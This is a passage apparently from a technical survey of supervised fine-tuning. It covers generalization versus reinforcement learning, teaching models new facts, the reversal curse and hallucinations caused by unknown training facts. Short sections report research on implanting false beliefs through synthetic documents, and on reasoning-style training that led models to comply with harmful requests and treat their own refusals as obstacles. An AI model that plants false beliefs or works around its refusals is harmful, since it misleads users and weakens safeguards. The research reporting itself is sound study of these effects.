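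A developer's instructions to its writers also settle conflicts between aims. OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness first when producing InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. Developers can also teach a model to change its behavior on request. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes paired examples with and without written reasoning, so that the model learns to follow the user's choice of mode rather than guess it from the subject.

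A factual example affects a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. Suppose an SFT example pairs the question "Who runs Tarn Logistics?" with the answer "Okoro", a name the model has never seen. The example teaches the fact, but it may also teach the model to give a name when it doesn't know the answer. This is a reason to remove facts the model doesn't already know from SFT data.

Ren and colleagues trained three pretrained models only on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning, and all three became considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning did much less damage, which shows that the style of the solutions mattered more than their mathematics. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 67.3%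 after training with it. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to keep working at a problem until they solved it, and that they treated their own refusals as another obstacle.

### Memorizing and generalizing

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns a rule from training or only the training cases. In one task, a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to find a route through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the rule in force.

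The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of card games won or of correct steps along the route under the unfamiliar rules.

| Task | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
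| Route described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Route shown in pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL's gains at cards were small, so most of the contrast comes from the collapse after SFT. RL also depended on the first round of SFT. Without it, every RL run on the text version of the card game failed, because the model's rambling answers contained nothing the scoring program could reward. But after too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the new rules.

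In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the puzzles when the prompt renamed the commands. But when the researchers kept the new prompt and scored the old commands as correct, it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. These had been the same in every training example, so the model could produce the right answers without using them.

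Lin and colleagues then replaced the commands in each example with random words and separately added written reasoning to the answers. The table shows the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen solved.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Commands renamed as numbers | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 33 | 9 |
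| SFT, written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT, both changes | 100 | 98 | 58 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 36 | 10 |

Varied commands fixed the failure to follow instructions, and written reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The comparison with RL is less reliable, because the researchers used these same tests to choose the best checkpoint to report for each method, and their RL run with Llama solved only 43% of even the familiar puzzles. RL also still did better when Llama played the card game with five cards.

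Stopping training too early can also make it seem that SFT doesn't generalize. Ren and colleagues found that after one pass through their mathematics data, Qwen3-14B had improved at mathematics but gained little, or got worse, on several other kinds of task. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Performance on several tests fell before it recovered.

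*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons with reinforcement learning (RL) gave supervised fine-tuning (SFT) too little data. In the paper's RL runs, a model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, while the usual SFT dataset had one. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per problem did worse than RL. SFT roughly matched RL when it used the same number of answers, about 138,000, many of them wrong. It did better than RL when 90% of the data came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

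Other researchers change the training procedure. Wu and colleagues reweight the loss, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data for models that handle images as well as text.

The claim that "SFT memorizes" is therefore too broad, but the replies don't show that RL is unnecessary. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model already trained with RL on the same puzzles, and most of the data in Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from an RL-trained model. In both cases, SFT passed on good solutions that had been found through RL.

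## Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

A new fact is harder to teach than a style of answering, because the pretrained weights don't already contain it. Developers now have methods that work fairly well, but they require far more training text than the facts would seem to need. A model that can recite a new fact often still can't use it.

### From a document to a training set

Suppose Tarn Logistics, the invented company, published this notice after a model's training data ended:

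*Tarn Logistics has named Okoro as chief executive. Okoro joined the company in 2014 and has managed its Rotterdam depot since 2019. Marsh, who has led Tarn since 2011, retires in March 2026.*

To teach the model this without putting the notice in its context, a developer first splits the notice into single facts, such as "Okoro joined Tarn in 2014". A language model then writes many versions of each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and implications, for example that Okoro had worked at Tarn for several years before taking over the Rotterdam depot. The developer trains on all this text with the usual next-token loss, then tests the model without the notice in its context.

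| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Who is the chief executive of Tarn Logistics? | Okoro |
| Rewording | Who's in charge at Tarn these days? | Okoro |
| Combination | When did Okoro join Tarn, and which depot did Okoro manage? | 2014; Rotterdam |
| Inference | For how long did Marsh lead Tarn? | About 15 years |

A model that passes the first test can still fail the second. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, gives an example from GPT-4o. After training, the model correctly answered 103 when asked "how many degrees Fahrenheit" it was at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024. When the wording was changed to "the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit", it answered 93.

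### Why one statement isn't enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this problem with 100,000 invented people, so that no answers could come from the web. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and generated six-sentence biographies for them. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them with questions about the other half.

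| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

The models trained on one biography per person had memorized the text. When continuing a biography, they predicted the first token of each personal detail with over 99% accuracy. But a model with 682 million weights still couldn't answer the questions after 1,350 passes through the data. Birth dates were a partial exception, at 33% accuracy, and in these biographies the birth date always came right after the name.

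That exception suggests the explanation. When a network predicts someone's employer at the end of a biography, it can use all the earlier text. A birth date, a university and a subject together identify the person about as well as a name does, so the network can learn that somebody born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta, without linking the person's name to Meta. That doesn't help it answer a question about the employer that gives only the name.

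To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the details from the network's internal representation at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. It was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared when the network had trained on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order. Shuffling the sentences helps because the employer sometimes comes first, so the network has to predict it from the name alone.

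These models were tiny, and they learned their facts in pretraining on data that contained nothing else. A large pretrained model has already learned to associate facts with names, so it may need fewer versions of each new fact. The same experiments provide some support for this, because when only some of the people had varied biographies, accuracy rose for the others too.

When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into training from the beginning, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Training on documents and questions together therefore seems better than training on the documents first and the questions afterwards.

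### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on many paraphrases of a fact may still not learn something that a person would take for granted. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training data included 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, each paraphrased 30 times in the same order. It also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

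The table shows how often the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order (%) | Question in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The 50% score is partly due to strict marking, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The scores of zero are more informative. For facts trained with the name first, the model read the description and gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data, so it wasn't even close to answering correctly. Larger datasets, other training settings and Llama models gave the same result. However, GPT-4 could reverse a statement that was in its context.

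The simplified model from the section on weight updates shows why this happens. Training on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is" adds a multiple of that prompt's list, h, to w, the weights for "Hawthorne". To answer "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?", the weights for "Abyssal" must match the list for a prompt about Hawthorne. Training didn't strengthen that match because the example didn't involve predicting "Abyssal" from such a prompt.

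Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data stated these facts in each order, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama models without any assistant training showed a similar gap, which makes learned avoidance a less likely explanation.

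Changing the training procedure can reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, compared with 0% for Llama. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. The curse therefore seems to come from left-to-right prediction, and a different objective can avoid much of it.

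Most developers who fine-tune an existing model won't want to change its training objective. They can instead prompt the model that writes the training text to state each fact in both directions, so that some sentences name Okoro before the job and others name the job first.

### Rewriting on a large scale

In an early systematic attempt at this, *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 on generated questions and answers about sports events after its knowledge cutoff. They compared two ways of deciding how much to generate. Token-based scaling sets the amount by length, while fact-based scaling starts from a list of facts and generates text for each. Both could improve the model's answers, but token-based scaling covered the facts unevenly. With the Tarn notice, for instance, a model told to write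 fifty questions might write forty about the new chief executive and none about Rotterdam.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because later methods generate far more text and more kinds of text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, which lists the people, places and things in a document and has a language model describe how they are related. The number of possible descriptions grows much faster than the document. The Tarn notice has four obvious entities (Tarn, Okoro, Marsh and the depot), which make six pairs, but a document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs.

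The main EntiGraph experiment used articles and stories from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-4 expanded 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million, and the researchers continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the result. The model's accuracy on the questions without access to the source text rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of generated text, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points.

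In Active Reading, a model proposes its own ways to study each document, such as paraphrasing it, linking it to other knowledge or drawing analogies, and then carries them out in writing. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, report that a model with eight billion weights trained on this text answered 66% of a set of difficult factual questions based on Wikipedia. They report a 313% improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that ordinary fine-tuning scored about 16%. On questions about companies' financial reports, the score rose from about 10% to only 26%. The researchers also used the method to generate a trillion tokens about Wikipedia, and a model trained on them beat models with hundreds of billions of weights on factual questions.

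Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *SPA* whether such elaborate methods are necessary. Their method repeatedly gives a language model seven fixed prompts, which ask for the key concepts in a text, a mind map, its implications, searching questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and an explanation by a teacher. They compared this with other methods on QuALITY and on 974 questions about 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They trained Llama 3 8B on 455 million tokens for QuALITY and Qwen2.5-7B on 120 million for SQuAD. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without the source text.

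| Training text | SQuAD | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| Paraphrases only | 86.9 | not tested |
| Questions and answers only | 89.6 | 52.3 |
| EntiGraph | not tested | 56.2 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 | 51.8 |
| SPA | 91.3 | 57.0 |

Without this training, the Qwen model scored 91.4% on SQuAD when it had the passages in its context, so training on enough rewritten text worked almost as well as supplying the passages. A later section compares fine-tuning with retrieval more generally. SPA's lead over Active Reading on SQuAD is only about ten questions, too few to show that one method is better. Its lead over EntiGraph on QuALITY is just as small, although SPA's text came from a cheaper and apparently weaker model than the GPT-4 Turbo used for EntiGraph.

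The most surprising result in the table is that enough plain paraphrases brought the model within five points of the best method on SQuAD. Each SQuAD answer is a phrase from the passage, so the questions mostly test recall, and many paraphrases may be enough for that. All the methods did much worse on QuALITY, where the articles average about 5,000 tokens and the questions require more understanding.

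Variety in the training text still matters. With 22 million tokens of training text for SQuAD, the seven prompts together gave 87.7%, while single prompts gave between 79.0% and 85.5%. SEAL, in which a model learns by reinforcement learning to write its own training data, did well with small amounts of text but reached only 74.2% at 120 million tokens. Its texts had become very similar to one another. The exact mixture of prompts doesn't seem to be critical, though, since Tang and colleagues got 88.2% after dropping five of the seven.

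The SQuAD experiment used about 4,000 tokens of training text for every token of source text. At that rate, a 100,000-token manual would need 400 million tokens of training text. Training on this much text gives the model practice at reaching the same facts from many different prompts. The volume isn't needed for storage, because the manual's information would easily fit in a small adapter, as estimated in the section on weight updates.

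### Combining facts and drawing conclusions

A model can recall a fact reliably and still fail to use it in simple reasoning. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested models that had learned the invented biographies well enough to answer direct questions. They fine-tuned the models to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Even when the models could give everyone's birth month correctly, they failed on people who weren't in the fine-tuning examples unless they first wrote down the month. The models were also barely better than guessing at comparing two people's universities by rank, even after 2.5 million training examples.

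The same limitation appears in larger models. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on commercial models, found that models were generally poor at using newly trained facts in multi-step reasoning, even when they could answer direct questions about them. Calculating with numbers is easier when they are in the context, because otherwise the model has to retrieve them from its weights and process them without writing down an intermediate result.

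One remedy is for the model to write the facts down before it answers, as current assistants that reason in writing routinely do. Another is to put the conclusions in the training text, as SPA's "implications" prompt does. But nobody can list every conclusion in advance. For example, someone might ask whether Okoro joined Tarn before or after Marsh took over, and the rewriting model may not have included that in the text.

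*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT is the wrong training signal for teaching a model new facts and that reinforcement learning can do better. Its method, GRIN, starts with SFT on single facts that the model has extracted from each document. The model then writes varied questions and answers with a document in its context. In the last stage, it answers those questions without the document, and a program scores the answers.

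Since reinforcement learning can't strengthen an answer that the model never produces, GRIN adds the correct answer to the model's own eight attempts. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

A = R − mean(R)

An answer in the right format earns 0.5, plus up to 0.5 for wording similar to the correct answer and 1 for containing a key word. If all eight attempts get only the format right, they earn 0.5 each and the correct answer earns 2. The mean of these nine rewards is 0.67, so the correct answer's advantage is 1.33. GRIN multiplies an ordinary supervised update towards the correct answer by this advantage. The multiplier falls to 0.67 once four of the eight attempts also earn 2, and to zero when all eight do. The method therefore behaves like SFT while the model doesn't know a fact and increasingly like reinforcement learning as the model learns it.

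Hou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on 776 encyclopedia passages that were new to the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Recall | Combination | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Self-Tuning, the best earlier method based on SFT | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| GRIN with SFT in the last stage | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| GRIN with ordinary reinforcement learning | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
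| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 |
| No training, passage in context | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 |

GRIN didn't improve recall over the best earlier method, but it scored more than four times as high on inference, not far below the model that had the passage in its prompt. On a second set of documents, the supervised methods stopped improving after about 15 training passes and were still below GRIN after 50.

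These results don't rule out that SFT in general can teach facts in a usable form. Hou and colleagues chose GRIN's questions for coverage at the expense of quality, and they say noisy questions could mislead SFT, which puts the version with SFT in the last stage at a disadvantage. GRIN's training also prompts the model to recall relevant facts in writing before it answers, which Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to do, so some of the gain on inference may come from that habit. None of the supervised methods in the comparison used rewriting on the scale of EntiGraph or SPA. GRIN's average lead over Self-Tuning was only about three points on the second set of documents with a Llama model of three billion weights.

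### Training examples that the model doesn't learn

Fine-tuned models fail even to recall some of their training examples. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on their own SFT data after the training loss had stopped falling. On average over ten datasets, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned. The researchers call this incomplete learning, which differs from catastrophic forgetting because the model may never have learned these examples.

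Xue and colleagues measured this indirectly. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question by adding plausible wrong answers, and counted the example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of repeated attempts. With five attempts, this means the model never chose correctly. Random guessing among four options would usually get at least one of the five right, so in these cases the model probably consistently favors a wrong answer. But a model that chooses the wrong option might still write the training answer correctly when given the original prompt.

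The researchers identified five causes and tried a remedy for each. The Tarn examples in the table are invented. The results are percentages before and after each remedy, and all but the first are accuracies for Qwen-7B.

| Cause | In the Tarn example | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks background knowledge | The notice mentions a bonded warehouse, and the model doesn't know what that is | Continued pretraining on related documents | Gaps covered on medical questions: 65.3 to 82.1 |
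| The example conflicts with pretraining | The model is confident that Marsh runs Tarn | Continued pretraining on documents about the disputed facts | Science questions: 68.1 to 70.9 |
| The training data contradict each other | An old file with no date still names Marsh | Remove wrong examples and put conflicting but valid ones in separate batches | 82.3 to 85.1 |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | The Tarn examples come first, followed by thousands on other subjects | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from sets where accuracy falls | 78.5 to 79.8 |
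| Rare or complex examples get too little training | Only one example involves a calculation with dates | Add passes until results on validation data stop improving | 88.2 to 90.1 |

The evidence is strongest for missing background knowledge. On the medical questions, increasing SFT from two passes to ten covered hardly any more of the gaps (66.8%). Continued pretraining made a large difference, using documents that explained the concepts involved but excluded the text of the unlearned examples. So if a model fails to learn a fact, its developer may do better to teach it the surrounding subject than to repeat the fact.

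For the other causes, gains of one to three points are weak evidence for the diagnosis. Extra documents or extra passes might have helped with many kinds of example, whatever had caused the failures. The categories also overlap. If the model confidently names Marsh, more training on Okoro might be enough to correct it, and the failure would then count as both a conflict and too little training.

### Whether a trained-in statement becomes a belief

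A model that answers "Okoro" after training may have learned little more than a response to one kind of question. It would be more natural to say the model believes Okoro runs Tarn if the fact also influenced its related answers, if it kept to the fact when challenged, and if it stopped reverting to the old answer. "Belief" here describes the model's behavior and does not imply that it has or lacks experiences.

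Hou and colleagues measured how often old answers return. Qwen3-4B wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, and another model changed the names, dates and other details consistently, so the 252 resulting articles contradicted what Qwen would have said. Before training, Qwen gave its original answer at least once in five attempts for 89.9% of the questions. This fell to 24.1% after GRIN, to 39.6% with SFT in the last stage, and to 2.5% with the changed article in Qwen's context.

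Training had made the new answer more probable without removing the old one. The test is strict because a question fails if any of five attempts gives the old answer. A model that gave the old answer 5% of the time on every question would fail about 23% of questions, since 1 − 0.95⁵ is 0.23. But a deployed model may answer the same question thousands of times, so even a 5% rate would give many users the former chief executive's name.

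Synthetic document fine-tuning takes the rewriting approach further. A language model writes many varied documents, such as news reports, textbook passages and forum posts, that all treat a chosen claim as true. The developer then trains another model on them with next-token prediction. Safety researchers have used this method to implant false claims in a model and study how it behaves when it treats them as true.

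Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such facts were implanted. They checked whether a claim affected answers several logical steps away, such as rough numerical estimates that depended on it, and whether it held up when the model examined its own answers and when they argued against it. They also used simple classifiers on the network's internal representations to see whether implanted facts looked different from ordinary knowledge. Prompting the model with the claim, or editing a few weights directly, produced only shallow effects, but synthetic document fine-tuning often implanted facts that behaved much like genuine knowledge.

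It didn't always work. When challenged, the model more readily abandoned claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world, and the classifiers could distinguish these claims from facts it had learned normally. This seems reasonable if beliefs depend on one another. Okoro's appointment conflicts with little else in the weights, so enough varied documents would probably establish it. A claim that Rotterdam is in Japan would conflict with what the model had learned about Dutch ports, European rivers and shipping routes, so it would be hard to write enough documents to outweigh that.

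Because the method can implant false claims, developers have to be careful with documents that discuss them. Suppose a fact-checking article in the training data reads "It is not true that Okoro has left Tarn Logistics". Training on this sentence with the next-token loss makes "left Tarn Logistics" more probable after "Okoro has". The network can learn to predict those words only after "It is not true that", but the loss on this one sentence doesn't require it to. The risk is probably greater when a single warning at the top of a long document is meant to cover every claim below it. It would be safer to have the rewriting model state the truth directly, for example "Okoro still runs Tarn Logistics", and leave out the rumour.

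## False answers and lost abilities after fine-tuning

Teaching a model new facts can damage what it already knew, including unrelated knowledge and skills. After learning who runs Tarn Logistics, a model may name the wrong country for Milan or stop following formatting instructions. The damage to facts and to skills seems to have partly different causes, and some of both kinds can be reversed.

### New facts and false answers

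Researchers have to establish what a model knows before they can measure how much fine-tuning damages that knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 questions built from the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question ten times, with different sample questions and answers in the prompt, and each time recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at random according to its probabilities. They used these answers to sort the questions into four groups.

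| Group | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right every time | 24 |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right some of the time | 23 |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a random one sometimes is | 17 |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36 |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on test questions outside the training data peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and the more unknown facts its training data contained, the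 worse it did on the test.

A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about four points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that didn't appear in training, though the effect was smaller (the coefficient on U was −3.0 instead of −8.3). For example, learning where places are could lead to false answers about who founded a company.

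Average accuracy over all test questions understates how much fine-tuning can harm a model's recall of well-known facts. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly at its best checkpoint, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A model trained only on "maybe known" facts still answered 97.5% of those questions correctly after 50 passes.

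Few developers would make 50 passes through their data, and the study used only one model and short questions with short answers. It also didn't use large-scale rewriting, which now works best for teaching facts, so the formula's numbers may not apply to a model trained on thousands of versions of the Tarn notice.

### Guessing or overwriting

One explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Gekhman and colleagues tested a remedy by replacing the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy didn't fall with longer training. Over the whole test, it gave right answers to about 36% of the questions and wrong answers to 22%, while the ordinary model at its best got 43% right and 57% wrong.

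The alternative explanation is that new facts overwrite old ones. This could happen because the network runs out of room, or because an update for one fact disturbs similar facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

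Next, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that blended real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million blended names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, but training on random labels never lowered it by more than about four points, however many there were.

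To check that similarity was responsible, the researchers also replaced one or two tokens of the blended names with pieces of random labels. The table shows how similar the model's representation of each kind of name was to those of real cities before training, and how much accuracy dropped after the model learned 10,000 facts.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop on old facts (points) |
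|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Blended name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Blended name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Blended name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Limited capacity can't explain this pattern, because a full model would lose old facts whatever the new places were called. But capacity can matter in other models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a tiny model with six million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even when they penalized changes to its earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1,900 tokens per weight, lies between the two, so capacity might limit updates to some small models trained for a very long time.

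### A memory model of interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity by treating the network as a memory of paired vectors. For the fact that Milan is in Italy, the key k is the network's representation of "Milan", and u is the direction that raises the score of "Italy". A single matrix stores all the pairs:

W = Σ u kᵀ

The score of an answer y for a subject with representation k is u_y · (W k). As in the simplified model from the section on weight updates, training on a new fact changes the scores for an old one in proportion to the overlap between their representations, k_new · k_old. Training on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan. Once that score exceeds the score of Italy, the model wrongly answers that Milan is in Greece.

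When a model learns many facts, these unwanted changes partly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of S, where S is the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old subject. Forgetting should therefore increase with the learning rate and with S, and decrease with the lead the correct answer had before training.

This model predicts the order of the rows in the table, but it doesn't fit all the results if the similarities listed there measure the overlap. A million random labels with an overlap of 0.45 would give an S of about 200,000, and 10,000 blended names would give about 5,000, yet the labels did less damage. The overlap that matters must be much smaller for labels than the listed similarity. Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative, and it is probably best used that way.

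Their experiments on parts of the network fit the idea that learning new facts and losing old ones go together. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The researchers trained one kind of layer while freezing the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

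| Layers trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protected the model's old facts and taught it the question format, but almost none of the new facts. This method is useful to a developer who wants to teach only the format.

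Penalizing changes to the model's predictions worked better. Kaplan and colleagues call their version self-distillation, although the teacher is an earlier copy of the model with no extra context. It reduced the drop on old facts from about 15 points to two, while the model learned nearly as many new ones. In the experiment with invented places, penalizing changes to the weights left the drop near ten points unless the penalty was strong enough to hinder learning. Self-distillation also moved the network's representations of old places about half as far as ordinary SFT did (5% against 11%), and no further than learning random labels did.

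Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. The evidence for this is good for well-known facts, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from the name of a city, so it could learn to guess about labels like that without starting to guess about Milan. The two explanations also cover somewhat different errors, since interference accounts for mistakes on questions the model used to answer correctly, and guessing accounts for its attempts at questions it could never answer.

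### Which unknown facts do the most harm

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the overall share of unknown facts matters less than how they are distributed. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions, holding out 1,000 of the people it had learned about for the test.

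When all the training questions about one attribute, such as university, concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people in the test. The model also gave more false answers to real questions from Wikidata. When the training data included some familiar people for that attribute, accuracy fell slowly at first and sharply only once unfamiliar people dominated. Without familiar people, even a few unfamiliar ones severely reduced accuracy.

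That comparison is imperfect because removing the familiar people also gives the model less practice with questions about the attribute. Still, it suggests that a developer teaching a model about Okoro should include questions about chief executives the model already knows.

Dang and colleagues also measured the network's attention to the person's name as it began its answer. Attention and accuracy both fell as the share of unfamiliar people in the training data rose. When they added a penalty that held the attention layers' output steady, the model lost less accuracy on the affected attribute. Ending the training with familiar people, who made up 20% of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on familiar people.

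The damage depended more on a task's wording than on its meaning. Training on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people reduced performance by 25.6% on the same task, by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. These results make guessing and interference harder to distinguish, because a network that answers from the wording of a question and gives little weight to the name is, in effect, guessing, and it will do so wherever similar wording appears.

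### Matching training data to what the model knows

If unknown facts cause false answers, a developer who wants only to teach a way of answering can remove those facts from the SFT data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned SFT in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). In their best method, Recall Rewrite, a language model splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The language model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

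The researchers applied this to 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. Qwen3-4B already knew 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge, so most of the text was kept. They fine-tuned one version of the model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, asked each for 500 short biographies, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims was 36.0% with the original answers and 56.2% with the rewritten ones. But the model trained on rewritten answers declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with four for the other version, and it made 2,561 supported claims instead of 5,061. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much a false statement would harm the user.

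A simpler method, training on the base model's own answers, didn't help. Those answers also contained false claims, which training reinforced.

Becker and colleagues also varied only the share of known claims. Every version of the data had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims in the training answers (%) | Supported claims in biographies (%) | Biographies refused, out of 500 |
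|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.8 | 214 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 13 |
| 0 | 39.1 | 4 |

This is good evidence for the guessing explanation, since overwriting wouldn't explain why the same 302 refusals had such different effects. The refusals mark the limit of the model's knowledge if the ordinary answers contain only what it knows, but otherwise they look arbitrary. When half the claims were known, the results were hardly better than when none were, so a developer may have to remove nearly all the unknown claims to get much benefit.

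The method also made the model too cautious. On a test with made-up concepts, it refused 66.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 43.9%, but more of its refusals were mistaken.

### Lost skills and how researchers measure them

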